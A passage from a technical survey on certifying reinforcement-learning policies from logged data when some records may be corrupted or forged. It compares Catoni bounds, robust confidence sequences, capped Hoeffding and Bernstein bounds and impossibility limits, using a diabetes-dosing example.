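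A short calculation gives the same limit. Altering a record can change its ψ from −ln 2 to ln 2 at most, a difference of 2 ln 2. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* uses the same step for tests that add up clipped scores. Catoni's bound therefore still holds after k alterations if the tester replaces ln(1/δ) with

L = ln(1/δ) + 2k ln 2,

both in the width and in the choice of λ. The width becomes infinite when 2L reaches n. In a long log, this happens when k/n is 1/(4 ln 2), or 36%.

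With 1,500 records, the width is 0.18σ if the tester allows for 15 altered records, 0.32σ for 49, and 0.63σ for 150. These widths are about half those for median of means.

The 36% limit applies to the proof. The estimate itself stays finite as long as genuine records outnumber forged ones, because each forged record has an influence of at most ln 2, which a distant genuine record can balance. For Lugosi and Mendelson's trimmed mean, Bhatt and colleagues give a corresponding limit of 6%, while de Juan and Mazuelas give 13%. The 6% figure matches the point where the cut-offs cross. Bhatt and colleagues also note that Lugosi and Mendelson did not try to maximize their limit, so these percentages are a poor basis for ranking the estimators.

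In the dosing example, σ is 0.78. If the tester knows σ, the good policy passes with an allowance for about 20 altered records, compared with 40 for one-sided trimming. Most of the gap arises because the calculation ignores that weighted returns are never negative. A genuine record can pull the estimate down only slightly, so altering it changes ψ by little more than ln 2. A tester who uses this limit can allow for about 40 altered records.

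### Retesting a policy as data arrive

All the certificates so far assume that the tester fixes the number of records in advance. Waudby-Smith and colleagues discuss "gated deployment", in which a new policy replaces the old one as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary confidence bound is not valid here, for the same reason that adding episodes to an inconclusive CORE-RL test breaks its guarantee. For a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, checking ten times at even intervals raises the false rejection rate to about 19%. With unlimited data and continuous checking, the rate can reach 100%, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015).

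A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives one interval for each sample size, and with probability at least 1 − δ all of them contain the true value, so the tester can check after every record and stop at any time. Stopping early also saves data. In survey experiments, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) found average savings that often exceeded 25% compared with a fixed sample size (*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*).

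### Wang and Ramdas's confidence sequences

*Huber-Robust Confidence Sequences* (Wang and Ramdas, 2023) combines continuous checking with protection against corruption. The tester must know upper limits on the standard deviation of genuine records (σ) and on the corrupted share (ε). A version for data with infinite variance replaces σ with a limit on a lower moment. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) addresses the case where ε is unknown.

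The test works like the betting bound, but each record x multiplies the tester's imaginary money, which again starts at one unit, by

e^ψ(λ(x − r)) / (1 + λ²σ²/2 + 1.5ε),

where ψ is the bounded function and r is the value being tested, such as the required level. If the policy is worth r or less, the numerator has an expected value of at most 1 + λ²σ²/2 on genuine records. It always lies between 1/2 and 2, so corrupting a share ε of the distribution can raise that expected value by at most 1.5ε. The denominator covers both, and the money therefore does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to whole sequences, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the certificate approves the policy once the money reaches 20.

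The confidence sequence contains every value that neither this test nor its mirror image has ruled out, with each test run at half the error rate. Wang and Ramdas set λ = √ε/(2σ) and prove that, for ε up to 1/7 and a long enough log, the interval is very likely to be at most 28σ√ε wide. No method can guarantee a width below σ√ε. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (Wang and Ramdas, 2022) gives intervals whose width shrinks towards zero, but it assumes clean data and lets λ fall as the log grows. Under corruption, λ has to stay constant because the allowance of 1.5ε per record does not shrink, and a smaller λ would give each genuine record too little influence to outweigh it.

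For σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees a width of 2.8, but in a long clean log the interval is typically about 0.65 wide. The denominator subtracts about 0.016 per record and a distance d from the true mean adds 0.05d, so each end settles where the two balance, about 0.32 from the mean. A safety certificate needs only the lower end, and choosing λ = √(3ε)/σ reduces that end's distance from the mean to 0.17.

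In the dosing example, the choice of λ determines whether the good policy passes. With 1,500 records and ε = 0.01, Wang and Ramdas's λ gives the policy a typical lower bound of 0.16, below the required 0.26. The larger λ gives about 0.29, so the policy passes.

When the data have a known ceiling c, a robust betting method can lose less to corruption than damping does. In Wang and Ramdas's version, corruption lowers the bound by only cε. At ε = 0.01, if the tester caps the weighted returns at 2, the loss is 0.02, compared with 0.13 for damping. Damping loses less at this ε only when c is more than about 17σ.

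### Five forged records at the start

The guarantee holds if each new record is corrupted at random with probability at most ε, even by an adversary who reacts to earlier records. It does not cover an adversary who chooses which records to alter. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) gives robust tests for a wide range of hypotheses, with the same restriction.

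Continuous checking makes this gap easy to exploit. Five forged records at the start of the stream multiply the money by almost 2⁵ = 32, so the tester approves the policy before any genuine record arrives. Random corruption at 1% would produce five such records in a row only once in ten billion attempts. If the tester waits for 1,500 records before approving anything, an attacker must replace about 47 of them to get the unsafe diabetes policy approved, assuming σ = 1 and Wang and Ramdas's λ.

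The tester can close the gap by raising the threshold. Altering one record can multiply the money by at most 4, by changing a factor of 1/2 to 2. If the tester fixes λ in advance, a threshold of 20 × 4ᵏ therefore keeps the error rate at 5% for any k alterations, however often the tester checks. The logarithm of 4ᵏ is 2k ln 2, which is the correction in Catoni's bound.

### A variance limit from the two policies

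All these methods except robust betting need σ. With importance sampling, the tester can bound σ using the expected squared weight, as with median of means. An attacker cannot influence the expected squared weight, because it depends only on the two policies. Metelli and colleagues express it through the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

For a single dosing decision, the expected squared weight is 3.25 and σ is at most 1.80. If the probabilities depend on the patient, the tester uses the largest value for any patient. With this limit on σ, the good policy still passes under Catoni's bound with an allowance for three altered records, whereas it failed under median of means with an allowance for one.

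The one-step values multiply over several decisions. The table repeats the dosing choice independently and again assumes that a good policy exceeds the required level by 0.18. The last column uses Wang and Ramdas's test with the larger λ and an unlimited log.

| Decisions | Expected squared weight | Limit on σ | Clean records needed, Catoni | Largest corrupted share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
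| 1 | 3.25 | 1.8 | 600 | 1 in 300 |
| 2 | 10.6 | 3.25 | 2,000 | 1 in 980 |
| 5 | 363 | 19 | 67,000 | 1 in 34,000 |
| 10 | 131,000 | 363 | 24 million | 1 in 12 million |

Growth is slower when the policies are more similar. If the behaviour policy chooses between two doses with equal probability and the evaluation policy gives one of them 60% of the time, the expected squared weight grows by a factor of only 1.04 per decision and reaches about 50 after 100 decisions.

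When situations differ, using the worst one at every step overstates the variance, and Metelli and colleagues call this limit "extremely conservative". Still, *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves that the variance itself grows at least exponentially with the number of decisions under fairly mild conditions. The paper also shows that the weight of a typical trajectory shrinks towards zero. With ten dosing decisions, the most common number of high doses is two, and a trajectory with two has a weight of 0.00024. The estimate therefore depends on rare trajectories with huge weights, which are the ones that a damping function suppresses.

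Metelli and colleagues replace the worst case with an average over the logged situations. The average is less conservative, but an attacker can lower it by rewriting the log to contain only situations where the two policies agree. Another option weights each reward by the ratio of how often the evaluation policy reaches that situation and takes that action to how often the logging policy does. Liu and colleagues show that the variance can grow as slowly as the square of the number of decisions if these ratios are bounded. However, the ratios depend on the environment, so the tester usually has to estimate them from the same log.

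Capping gives a limit on σ that does not depend on the number of decisions or on the log. Values between 0 and c with a mean of at most 1 have a variance of at most c, so a cap of 100 guarantees that σ is at most 10. But with ten dosing decisions, the same cap lowers the expected estimate for a policy with perfect returns from 1 to 0.21.

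## Limits that hold for every method

Every certificate loses power as the tester allows for more altered records. A better method can avoid only part of this loss, because an attacker can sometimes make an unsafe policy's log look exactly like a safe policy's log. No test can then approve the safe policy and refuse the unsafe one, however long the log is.

### The σ√ε limit

Suppose every clean record of an unsafe policy has the value v, and random corruption replaces each record, with probability ε, by a larger value v + a. Suppose also that a safe policy's clean records equal v with probability 1 − ε and v + a with probability ε. The safe policy's clean log then has the same distribution as the unsafe policy's corrupted log. So a certificate that approves the unsafe policy at most 5% of the time under this corruption also approves the safe policy at most 5% of the time.

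The safe policy's records have variance ε(1 − ε)a². If the tester knows only that the standard deviation is at most σ, a can be as large as σ/√(ε(1 − ε)). The two policies then differ in value by

εa = σ × √( ε / (1 − ε) ),

which is close to σ√ε when ε is small. With 1% corruption, the forged value lies about 10σ away and the gap is about 0.1σ. Under random corruption, no other choice of forged values gives a wider gap, because a larger shift in the mean would push the standard deviation of the altered log above σ.

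Adaptive corruption can double the gap. If the unsafe policy's records equal v − a with probability ε, an attacker who sees the log can replace those low values with v + a. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) finds the same doubling for normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1, where the unavoidable error is about 1.25ε if the attacker can only add records and 2.5ε if they can also remove them. Weighted returns are never negative, which prevents most of the doubling when σ is much larger than the policy's value.

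The limit is lower for data with light tails, where a distant forged value is easier to detect. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) uses the same construction but puts the forged value at only √(ln(1/ε)), so the mean shifts by ε√(ln(1/ε)). de Juan and Mazuelas list this as the best possible order for sub-Gaussian data, whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. For normal data, they list ε. At 1% corruption and ignoring constants, the limits are 0.1σ for heavy-tailed data, 0.021σ for sub-Gaussian data and 0.01σ for normal data. Importance-weighted returns usually have heavy tails, so the 0.1σ limit is the relevant one. The heavy-tailed limit starts to exceed the sampling error at about ln(2/δ)/ε records, which is 369 for 1% corruption and δ = 0.05.

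### The εb limit

If all values lie between 0 and b, an attacker can change a share ε of the records from 0 to b. This raises the mean by εb, so two policies whose means differ by εb can produce the same log. Changing a share ε of the records can never move the mean further, so the limit is exact for adaptive corruption. Random corruption gives a slightly smaller gap because it also overwrites records that were already high. That gap is ε(b − v), where v is the mean before corruption.

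A particular log can support a larger tolerance than the worst case. If values are never negative, one-sided trimming finds that tolerance, because it already counts the k largest values as zeros. In the dosing example, the good policy clears the required level by 0.18 and its high doses contribute 2 each, so the tolerance in an unlimited log is 0.18/2, or 9%, which would be 135 records in 1,500. Anderson's bound tolerated 82, and the remaining 53 are its margin for chance.

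The next table gives the largest share of altered data at which a certificate could still distinguish two policies that differ by 0.07, about the margin in the diabetes simulation.

| What the tester knows | Largest tolerable share | Records in 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 0.49% | 7.3 |
| σ = 3 | 0.054% | 0.8 |
| σ = 10 | 0.005% | 0.07 |
| b = 4 | 1.75% | 26 |
| b = 100 | 0.07% | 1.1 |
| b = 1,000 | 0.007% | 0.1 |

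### Less than one record in 1,500

With σ = 3, the tolerable share is (0.07/3)², or one record in 1,837. A version of the dosing example shows how an attacker could exploit this without forging any weights. Suppose the behaviour policy gives a rare dose once in 1,837 decisions and the evaluation policy gives it 7% of the time, so the dose's weight is about 129. All other doses return 0.234. If the rare dose always returns 0, the evaluation policy's value is just under the required 0.218, so the policy is unsafe. If the rare dose always returns 1, the policy's value is 0.288 and the weighted returns have a standard deviation of about 3.

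An attacker who rewrites the returns of the rare dose from 0 to 1 makes the unsafe policy look like the safe one. In 80% of logs with 1,500 records, the rare dose appears at most once, so altering one record is enough. A certificate that keeps its 5% error rate against one altered record can therefore approve the safe policy at most 25% of the time. If it must withstand two altered records, the limit falls to 10%. A log of a million records would contain about 544 rare doses, but the attacker would still need to alter only 0.054% of the log.

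The same reasoning limits what an algorithm can learn from a corrupted log. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) consider an attacker who uses the whole corruption budget on the combination of situation and action with the fewest records. With 100 combinations, at least one accounts for no more than 1% of the log. Altering 0.2% of the log can then shift that combination's average reward by 0.2. If a rival action's recorded average lies halfway between the true and the altered reward, the algorithm cannot tell which action is better, and in one of the two cases it loses 0.1 per decision. The unavoidable loss grows with the number of combinations, the number of decisions and ε. This loss remains even if the attacker can change only rewards and has not seen the log.

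*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye and Yang, 2023) gives an algorithm whose loss from corruption matches the known lower bound for linear problems. The algorithm needs the total amount of corruption as an input. Zhang and colleagues prove that some knowledge of this amount is necessary when the log covers some actions poorly.

### An unknown corrupted fraction

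A certificate faces the same difficulty, because the data do not reveal ε. Yuetian Luo and Chao Gao worked out the cost for normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1 in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*. If the tester knows ε, the shortest valid interval for the mean has a length of order

1/√n + ε.

If the tester knows only that ε is at most 5%, the best possible order is

1/√(ln n) + 1/√(ln(1/ε)).

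The second term vanishes if the log turns out to be clean, but the first remains. Halving 1/√n takes four times as many records, whereas halving 1/√(ln n) takes n⁴ records, for example a trillion instead of a thousand.

The interval has to include every mean that could have produced the log with up to 5% corruption. Suppose the log is clean and its true mean is 0. Could the mean instead be −r, with forged records making up the difference? The forged records would need the density

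20φ(x) − 19φ(x + r),

where φ is the standard normal density. This works except where the formula is negative, which happens only in the far left tail, more than about 0.051/r standard deviations out. For r = 0.01, that is 5.1 standard deviations from the mean, where there is almost no data. If the attacker forges nothing in that region, even 100 million records give a test at most about a 3% chance of telling the two cases apart. An ordinary 95% interval would extend only 0.0002 to either side at that sample size, but a valid one must nearly always reach down to −0.01.

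Normal data are a favourable case. For the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the same formula gives a valid density for any shift up to 0.051 at scale 1, so even unlimited clean records cannot rule out such a shift. Luo and Gao prove that the interval also never shrinks to zero for t-distributions, or for normal data if the adversary can remove records as well as add them. Nor does it shrink to zero if the tester knows σ only to within a factor of two. There is no penalty for not knowing ε exactly if the tester knows that it is at most about 1/√n, which is 39 records in 1,500.

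Luo and Gao give an adaptive interval that achieves the best possible order, but its constants are large. With 1,500 clean records, its lower end typically lies 0.77 below the mean, compared with 0.22 for a tester who uses the median and assumes 5% corruption. The adaptive interval would need more than 10⁴⁰ clean records to match the median-based one. For realistic logs, a tester with a credible upper limit on ε does better to assume that corruption is at that limit.

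### Which end of the interval a certificate needs

Cho and colleagues give a simpler example for pass/fail data, where 1 records a failure and 0 a success, and 10% of the records are ones. The policy may fail 10% of the time, or it may never fail and 10% of the records may be false failures. Both explanations give the same data, so any interval for the failure rate that allows for 10% corruption must include both 0 and 0.1, whatever the sample size.

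A safety certificate needs only the upper end of this interval. False failures make a policy look worse than it is, so they can keep a safe policy from being approved but cannot get an unsafe one approved. Failures recorded as successes have little effect if corruption is random, because the tester only has to divide the ordinary bound by 1 − ε. In a long log with at most 10% corruption, an observed failure rate of 10% gives an upper limit of 11.1%, and an observed rate of 1% gives 1.1%.

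Most of the penalty therefore does not apply to the upper end when the failure rate is close to zero and the corruption is random, but it does apply if an attacker can pick out the failures.

The same asymmetry can protect graded returns if the tester bounds the weighted shortfall instead of the weighted return. Random corruption can then reduce the expected average shortfall to no less than 1 − ε times its uncorrupted value. The good dosing policy has an average shortfall of 0.56. Allowing for 2% corruption raises this to 0.571, which lowers the policy's certified value by 0.011. Subtracting εb from the average return would lower it by 0.08, or by 20 if the ceiling b were 1,000.

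This does not contradict the σ√ε limit, because its proof for random corruption assumes that the test uses only the weighted returns. The tester also knows how often each weight should occur, and random corruption cannot target the rare records with large weights, although an adaptive attacker can, as the rare-dose example shows.

### Several quantities at once, and weaker adversaries

A certificate may have to bound several averages at once, such as the rates of different side effects. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends Luo and Gao's result to d normally distributed quantities. When ε is unknown, the smallest valid confidence region has a diameter of order 1/√(ln(n/d)) + 1/√(ln(1/ε)).

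Computation is a second obstacle, because the optimal region combines one-sided bounds in every direction, which takes time exponential in d. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of algorithms, a diameter of order 1/√m requires either an exponential number of steps or a number of records that grows as d raised to a power proportional to m. Estimating the averages requires neither, since fast methods reach the best possible accuracy without knowing ε. The extra difficulty comes from guaranteeing how accurate the estimate is. A certificate that needs only a few fixed bounds can avoid the computational problem by handling each quantity separately and dividing δ among them.

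The penalty is smaller against weaker adversaries. In *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, Wang, Chai and Gao (2026) assume that corruption enters before measurement. For example, a study might enrol the wrong patients but measure everyone with the same working instrument. The measurement noise blurs the corrupted records too, so they cannot fill in the density as precisely as Luo and Gao's construction requires. The table compares the orders of confidence interval length, ignoring constants, for 10,000 clean records with σ = 1.

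| What the tester knows | Order of length | At n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ε and σ | n^(−1/2) | 0.01 |
| σ, and corruption came before measurement | n^(−1/4) | 0.1 |
| Only that corruption came before measurement | At least n^(−1/8) | 0.32 |
| σ, with any random corruption | 1/√(ln n) | 0.33 |
| Neither, with any random corruption | Constant | 1 |

The tester has to choose the corruption model in advance. Wang and colleagues prove that an interval valid against any random corruption cannot also achieve the shorter length possible when the adversary is weaker. Someone who can edit the log can enter any number after the measurement, so the weaker model suits enrolment mistakes better than forgery.

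*Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (Xie, Gao and Lafferty, 2025) describes a case with no penalty for not knowing the corrupted fraction ε. It studies regression in which the inputs are correct and only the outcomes are corrupted, independently of the inputs. The paper's interval for a regression coefficient does not require ε, and its length is of order 1/(√n × (1 − ε)), the best possible even when ε is known. Corruption unrelated to the inputs adds noise but does not resemble a change in slope. If half the outcomes are corrupt, the interval is only about twice as long as it would be with no corruption.

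Suppose a certificate compares two policies on the same log, in which every action is recorded correctly but some returns are replaced by readings unrelated to the action. The tester multiplies each return by its importance weight minus 1 and averages the results to estimate the evaluation policy's value minus the behaviour policy's. Because the weights average 1, the false readings cancel on average. The harmful dosing policy is worse than the behaviour policy by 0.06, and corrupting half the returns this way would reduce the expected difference to 0.03 but could not reverse its sign. An attacker who sees the dose before changing the return can easily reverse the sign.

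### Where a limit on k could come from

Against an adaptive attacker, the tester needs a limit on the number of altered records, and that limit has to come from outside the log. One source is an audit, in which the tester compares a random sample of records with a trusted original, such as the insulin pump's own memory. If every sampled record matches, the tester can use the sample size to calculate a 95% upper confidence limit on the number of altered records in a log of 1,500.

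| Altered records the tester wants to allow for | Records to check |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,425 |
| 1 | 1,165 |
| 15 | 255 |
| 40 | 105 |

The audit's error rate adds to the certificate's, so a tester who wants an overall error rate of 5% has to divide that 5% between the two. An audit also cannot detect changes made afterwards, or originals that were already wrong.

Random checks are an inefficient way to rule out one or two forgeries. If weights vary widely, checking every record with a large weight works better. In the rare-dose example, a log of 1,500 records contains more than three rare doses only 1% of the time. Once the tester has verified every rare dose, no remaining record can contribute more than about 0.93. This limits a forger as a cap would, without lowering the estimate for a good policy.

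Restricting who can write to the log can also justify a limit on how many records an attacker can alter. Suppose 50 clinics each supply 30 records, and each clinic can write only its own. An attacker who takes over one clinic can alter 30 records, or 2% of the log. In the dosing example, one-sided trimming could allow for 40 altered records, so the certificate would remain valid with one compromised clinic but not two. This argument fails if the clinics share software or an administrator, since one intrusion could then reach every record.

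Known error rates in the data pipeline justify a limit on accidental errors, but only on the kinds that have been measured. A parser that misreads 1% of test notes may misread a much larger share of notes about unusual patients, whose records often have the largest weights.

One objection is that any such limit is a guess, so the certificate's 95% confidence holds only if the guess is right. Wang and colleagues accept that nobody can determine ε exactly in practice, but argue that a crude upper limit is easier to obtain. Their argument is reasonable for laboratory errors but less convincing for an attacker, who may know the limit and alter one more record than it allows.

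The tester can avoid assuming a specific number of altered records by reporting the largest k for which the policy still passes. With one-sided trimming and Hoeffding's width, this needs no correction for trying many values of k, because all the bounds hold whenever the clean log's average is not misleadingly high. For the good dosing policy, a typical log supports the statement that either the policy is safe or someone altered more than 40 records, with 95% confidence. Whoever decides whether to use the policy must still judge whether more than 40 altered records are plausible, and the people who run the clinics' computers may be able to judge that better than the statistician.

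## Corruption tolerance and statistical power side by side

Tolerating altered records is useful only if good policies still pass. We compare the certificates on both counts using the diabetes values again, with 1,500 records, δ = 0.05 and a required level of 0.218. Suppose the largest possible weight is 1,000, but every genuine weighted return is either 0 or 3. A weighted return of 3 occurs in 4.8% of records for the unsafe policy, whose value is 0.145, and in 12.3% for a good policy, whose value is 0.368. The tester knows in advance that a cap of 3 would not change any genuine weighted return and that the standard deviation σ is at most 1.

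The attacker replaces records that contribute 0 with the most damaging forgeries. The last column gives the largest number of altered records the tester can allow for and still pass the good policy on a typical log.

| Certificate | Known beforehand | Replacements needed for the unsafe policy | Good policy passes? | Altered records allowed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, no cap | Ceiling | 48 | No | None |
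| Empirical Bernstein, no cap | Ceiling | 22 | No | None |
| Weighted importance sampling | – | 1 | Yes, but with no valid error rate | None |
| Median of means, 6 blocks | σ | 4 | Yes | 0 |
| Catoni, bounded damping | σ | 19 | Yes | 8 |
| Robust confidence sequence | σ and ε | 55 | Yes | 0.5%, random corruption only |
| Anderson | Returns not negative | 53 | Yes | 22 |
| Hoeffding, cap of 3 | Cap | 84 | Yes | 27 |
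| Empirical Bernstein, cap of 3 | Cap | 77 | Yes | 34 |
| Hoeffding on fresh runs | Returns at most 1 | 157 | Yes | 177 |

(The first count is 48 instead of Ozisik and Thomas's 49 because their attacker adds records. The confidence sequence waits for all 1,500 records before deciding. The last row assumes 1,500 runs of the new policy itself, and an attacker who overwrites runs with returns near 0.)

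The replacement counts assume no allowance for altered records, except for the confidence sequence, which has one built in. Any such allowance requires an upper limit on how many records were altered, in addition to what the second column lists.

The replacement counts alone would be misleading. Hoeffding's bound without a cap takes more than twice as many forgeries to defeat as Catoni's, but it cannot certify even a perfect policy on a typical log.

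The capped empirical Bernstein bound has the largest allowance of any method that uses logged data, but only if the tester builds the allowance in correctly. The tester should set the k largest values to zero and then recompute both the average and the variance, because an attacker can shrink the sample variance as well as inflate the average. The clean log differs from the observed log in at most k records, and in this example no log that does so gives a bound below the recomputed one. The recomputed bound can therefore be too high only if the clean log's bound was too high.

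Catoni's method would allow for about 15 altered records instead of 8 if the tester also used the fact that returns are never negative. Median of means does worst among the valid certificates that can approve the good policy. With six blocks, its interval has a width of only 0.104, but four forged records in separate blocks are enough to control the median. Allowing for a single altered record widens the interval to 0.149, and the good policy then fails on a typical log.

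### The price of tolerance

All the useful allowances come from limiting what one record can contribute. With a cap c, altering a share ε of the log raises the average by at most cε. The tester subtracts this amount as well as Hoeffding's width. Let Δ be the good policy's margin, meaning the distance between its average capped return and the required level. A typical log passes once

Δ − cε ≥ c × √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

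which gives

n ≈ c² × ln(1/δ) / ( 2(Δ − cε)² ).

The good policy in the example has a margin of 0.15, and the cap is 3. The table gives rounded figures for δ = 0.05.

| Corrupted share allowed for | Records for a typical log to pass | Records for 90% power | Fresh runs for a typical log to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 | 1,080 | 67 |
| 1% | 940 | 1,690 | 77 |
| 2% | 1,660 | 3,000 | 89 |
| 3% | 3,750 | 6,760 | 105 |
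| 4% | 15,000 | 27,000 | 124 |
| 5% | No number suffices | No number suffices | 150 |

At the sizes in the second column, the policy's average is about equally likely to fall above or below the threshold, so the policy passes certification only about half the time. For 90% power, the expected average has to exceed the threshold by 1.28 standard errors. With this policy's standard deviation of 0.98, that takes about 80% more records. A tester who knows only that the values lie between 0 and 3 can guarantee 90% power with 3.5 times as many records as in the second column.

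These figures also assume that nobody has actually tampered with the log. If an attacker uses the whole budget to turn 3s into 0s, the good policy's average falls by a further cε. Allowing for 1% corruption then takes 1,660 records instead of 940, and at 2.5% no log is long enough.

A width based on the sample variance makes little difference on clean data here, but at 3% corruption it reduces the number of records needed from 3,750 to about 2,300. It cannot change the 5% limit, because at that level the allowance for corruption uses up the whole margin.

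### Choosing the cap

The largest share of corrupted records that any log can tolerate is Δ/c, here 0.15/3 or 5%. The number of clean records needed is ln(1/δ)/(2(Δ/c)²), so for a capped Hoeffding certificate, the cap that gives the most tolerance also needs the least clean data. Allowing for half of the largest share takes four times as many records as allowing for none, and allowing for nine tenths of it takes a hundred times as many.

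Lowering the cap does not always help, because it also lowers uncorrupted returns and therefore Δ. Suppose a different good policy has a weighted return of 3 in 10% of records, 12 in 1% and 0 in the rest. Its average weighted return is 0.42, and the required level is still 0.218.

| Cap | Average after capping | Margin | Clean records for a typical log to pass | Largest tolerable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
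| 2 | 0.22 | 0.002 | 1.5 million | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.112 | 1,070 | 3.7% |
| 6 | 0.36 | 0.142 | 2,670 | 2.4% |
| 12 | 0.42 | 0.202 | 5,290 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.202 | 37 million | 0.02% |

A cap of 3 removes three quarters of the value of the rare large returns, because the certificate cannot distinguish them from forgeries. A slightly lower cap also reduces the ordinary returns and leaves almost no margin.

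Choosing the best cap in advance takes some prior knowledge. Setting it too high is safer here than setting it too low, because doubling the best cap multiplies the required data by 2.5, while lowering it by a third multiplies the required data by about 1,400.

### Error from corruption, by type of data

Without a cap, the error from corruption depends on the estimator and on how heavy the data's tails are. The next table gives the known rates for a corrupted share ε, ignoring constants and the scale of the data. Most come from a summary by de Juan and Mazuelas. The trimmed mean's entry for infinite variance, which they leave blank, comes from a theorem by Oliveira and colleagues.

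| Data | Median of means | Trimmed mean | M-estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | ε | ε√ln(1/ε) | Not listed |
| Symmetric, including Student's t with finite variance | ε | Not listed | Not listed |
| Sub-Gaussian | ε^(2/3) | ε√ln(1/ε) | Not listed |
| Finite variance | √ε | √ε | √ε |
| Infinite variance, finite moment of order 1 + r | ε^(r/(1+r)) | ε^(r/(1+r)) | ε^(r/(1+r)) |

(The symmetric row also requires that the distribution is not too spread out near its median. For sub-Gaussian data, the median-of-means rate is an upper bound that experiments suggest cannot be improved for the whole class.)

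At 1% corruption, ε^(2/3) is 0.046, roughly twice ε√ln(1/ε) and half of √ε. If only moments up to order 1.5 are finite, the rate is ε^(1/3), or 0.22. For sub-exponential data, which have somewhat heavier tails than sub-Gaussian data, the trimmed mean has a rate of ε ln(1/ε), which is better than the ε^(2/3) rate of median of means. But both rates are 0.046 at 1% corruption, so the difference matters only when the corrupted share is much smaller.

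In the two heavy-tailed rows, all three estimators achieve the best possible rate. Catão and colleagues prove the same kind of bound for a broad family of estimators that give less weight to distant values. The rate is therefore no reason to prefer one of these estimators for heavy-tailed data, and the more important difference is what each requires the tester to know in advance.

Lugosi and Mendelson's trimmed mean needs only δ and an upper limit on the corrupted share, and it adapts to lighter tails without retuning. Median of means needs a different number of blocks for each type of data. M-estimators need a limit on the variance or on a lower moment. Bhatt and colleagues note that Lepski's method, which compares estimates computed under different assumed limits, can remove the need to know this limit but gives a looser error bound. However, a certificate has to subtract a numerical error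 bound, and calculating one for any of the three estimators requires a known limit on the spread of the data.

Bhatt and colleagues also find that the M-estimator's corruption limit falls as the tails get heavier, from 36% with finite variance to 26% for r = 0.5, 16% for r = 0.1 and 7% for r = 0.001. The limit for median of means stays at 40%. This difference rarely matters for a certificate, because corruption uses up the margin long before it reaches either limit. In the comparison above, Catoni's method could allow for only 8 corrupted records in 1,500, or about 0.5%.

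### Where importance-weighted returns belong

With a finite set of actions and a fixed number of steps, weighted returns are bounded, so they are technically sub-Gaussian. But the sub-Gaussian rates omit a constant that depends on how far the tails extend relative to σ. That constant would be huge in an example from *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021), where a ten-step trajectory can have a weighted return of around 10¹⁰. Such returns belong in the finite-variance row, where the error is of order σ√ε.

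Metelli and colleagues point out that, with continuous actions, importance weights have fat tails even when both policies are normal distributions. The weights have finite variance only if the evaluation policy's variance is less than twice the behaviour policy's. If it is three times as large, only moments below order 1.5 are finite, and the error from corruption is of order ε^(1/3) at best. More generally, when the evaluation policy's variance is at least twice the behaviour policy's, the exponent is roughly the behaviour policy's variance divided by the evaluation policy's. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* covers this case by assuming only that the weighted reward has a bounded moment of some order between 1 and 2.

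A tester can also check the log directly to see how much of the average comes from a few top records. The larger that share, the more an attack described by Lugosi and Mendelson can hide. The attacker lowers every value in the top ε/2 of the distribution to the cut-off for that group. This adds no extreme values, and the result looks like an honest log from a distribution with a shorter tail, so no estimator can recover what the attacker removed. In the Mountain Car log, the top 0.43% of records supplied about 71% of the estimate, so no choice of estimator would give a certificate both high tolerance and high power.

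### Which method to use

If the tester can justify in advance a cap that keeps most of the good policy's value, the capped empirical Bernstein bound with the k largest values set to zero is usually the best choice for logged data. Capped Hoeffding is simpler and nearly as good for short logs. It also makes planning easier, because the required sample size depends only on c, Δ, δ and ε.

Anderson's bound suits a tester who cannot specify an upper limit on the returns. In the comparison, it allowed for 22 altered records without one, against 27 for capped Hoeffding. However, it discards roughly the top 53 records before making any allowance for corruption, so it fails when the evidence for a good policy comes from fewer records than that.

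An M-estimator is attractive when the two policies imply a small σ but no cap is both low and harmless. On clean data, its interval is narrower than capped Hoeffding's whenever the cap exceeds about 2σ. This advantage disappears as the corrupted share grows. In the comparison, which used a cap of 3σ, Catoni's width was a third smaller than Hoeffding's, but its allowance was less than a third as large. The robust confidence sequence is the natural version of this method for a tester who needs to check a policy continuously and expects only random errors.

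Median of means works best for roughly symmetric data, which importance-weighted returns rarely are. It is more useful for combining whole sources, such as clinics, than for averaging individual records.

Weighted importance sampling should not be used to decide whether a policy passes if anyone could have forged records. It can still help find promising candidates for a separate final test.

### When to collect fresh runs

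A fresh run of the new policy needs no importance weight, so it can contribute at most 1. With the Hoeffding certificate and clean data, one fresh run can therefore replace c² logged records, where c is the cap. This means 9 records with a cap of 3 and 10,000 with a cap of 100, even if the cap doesn't lower the policy's estimated value. The gap widens when the tester allows for corruption. In the table, tolerating 3% corruption takes 3,750 logged records but 105 fresh runs, and fresh runs can tolerate any corrupted share below 15%.

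Long tasks often leave no alternative. With ten dosing decisions in a row, a cap of 100 lowered the expected estimate for a policy with perfect returns to 0.21, below the 0.218 required in the diabetes simulation, so no amount of logged data would get such a policy through the test. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) similarly argues that importance-sampling bounds in robotics need more data than anyone can collect.

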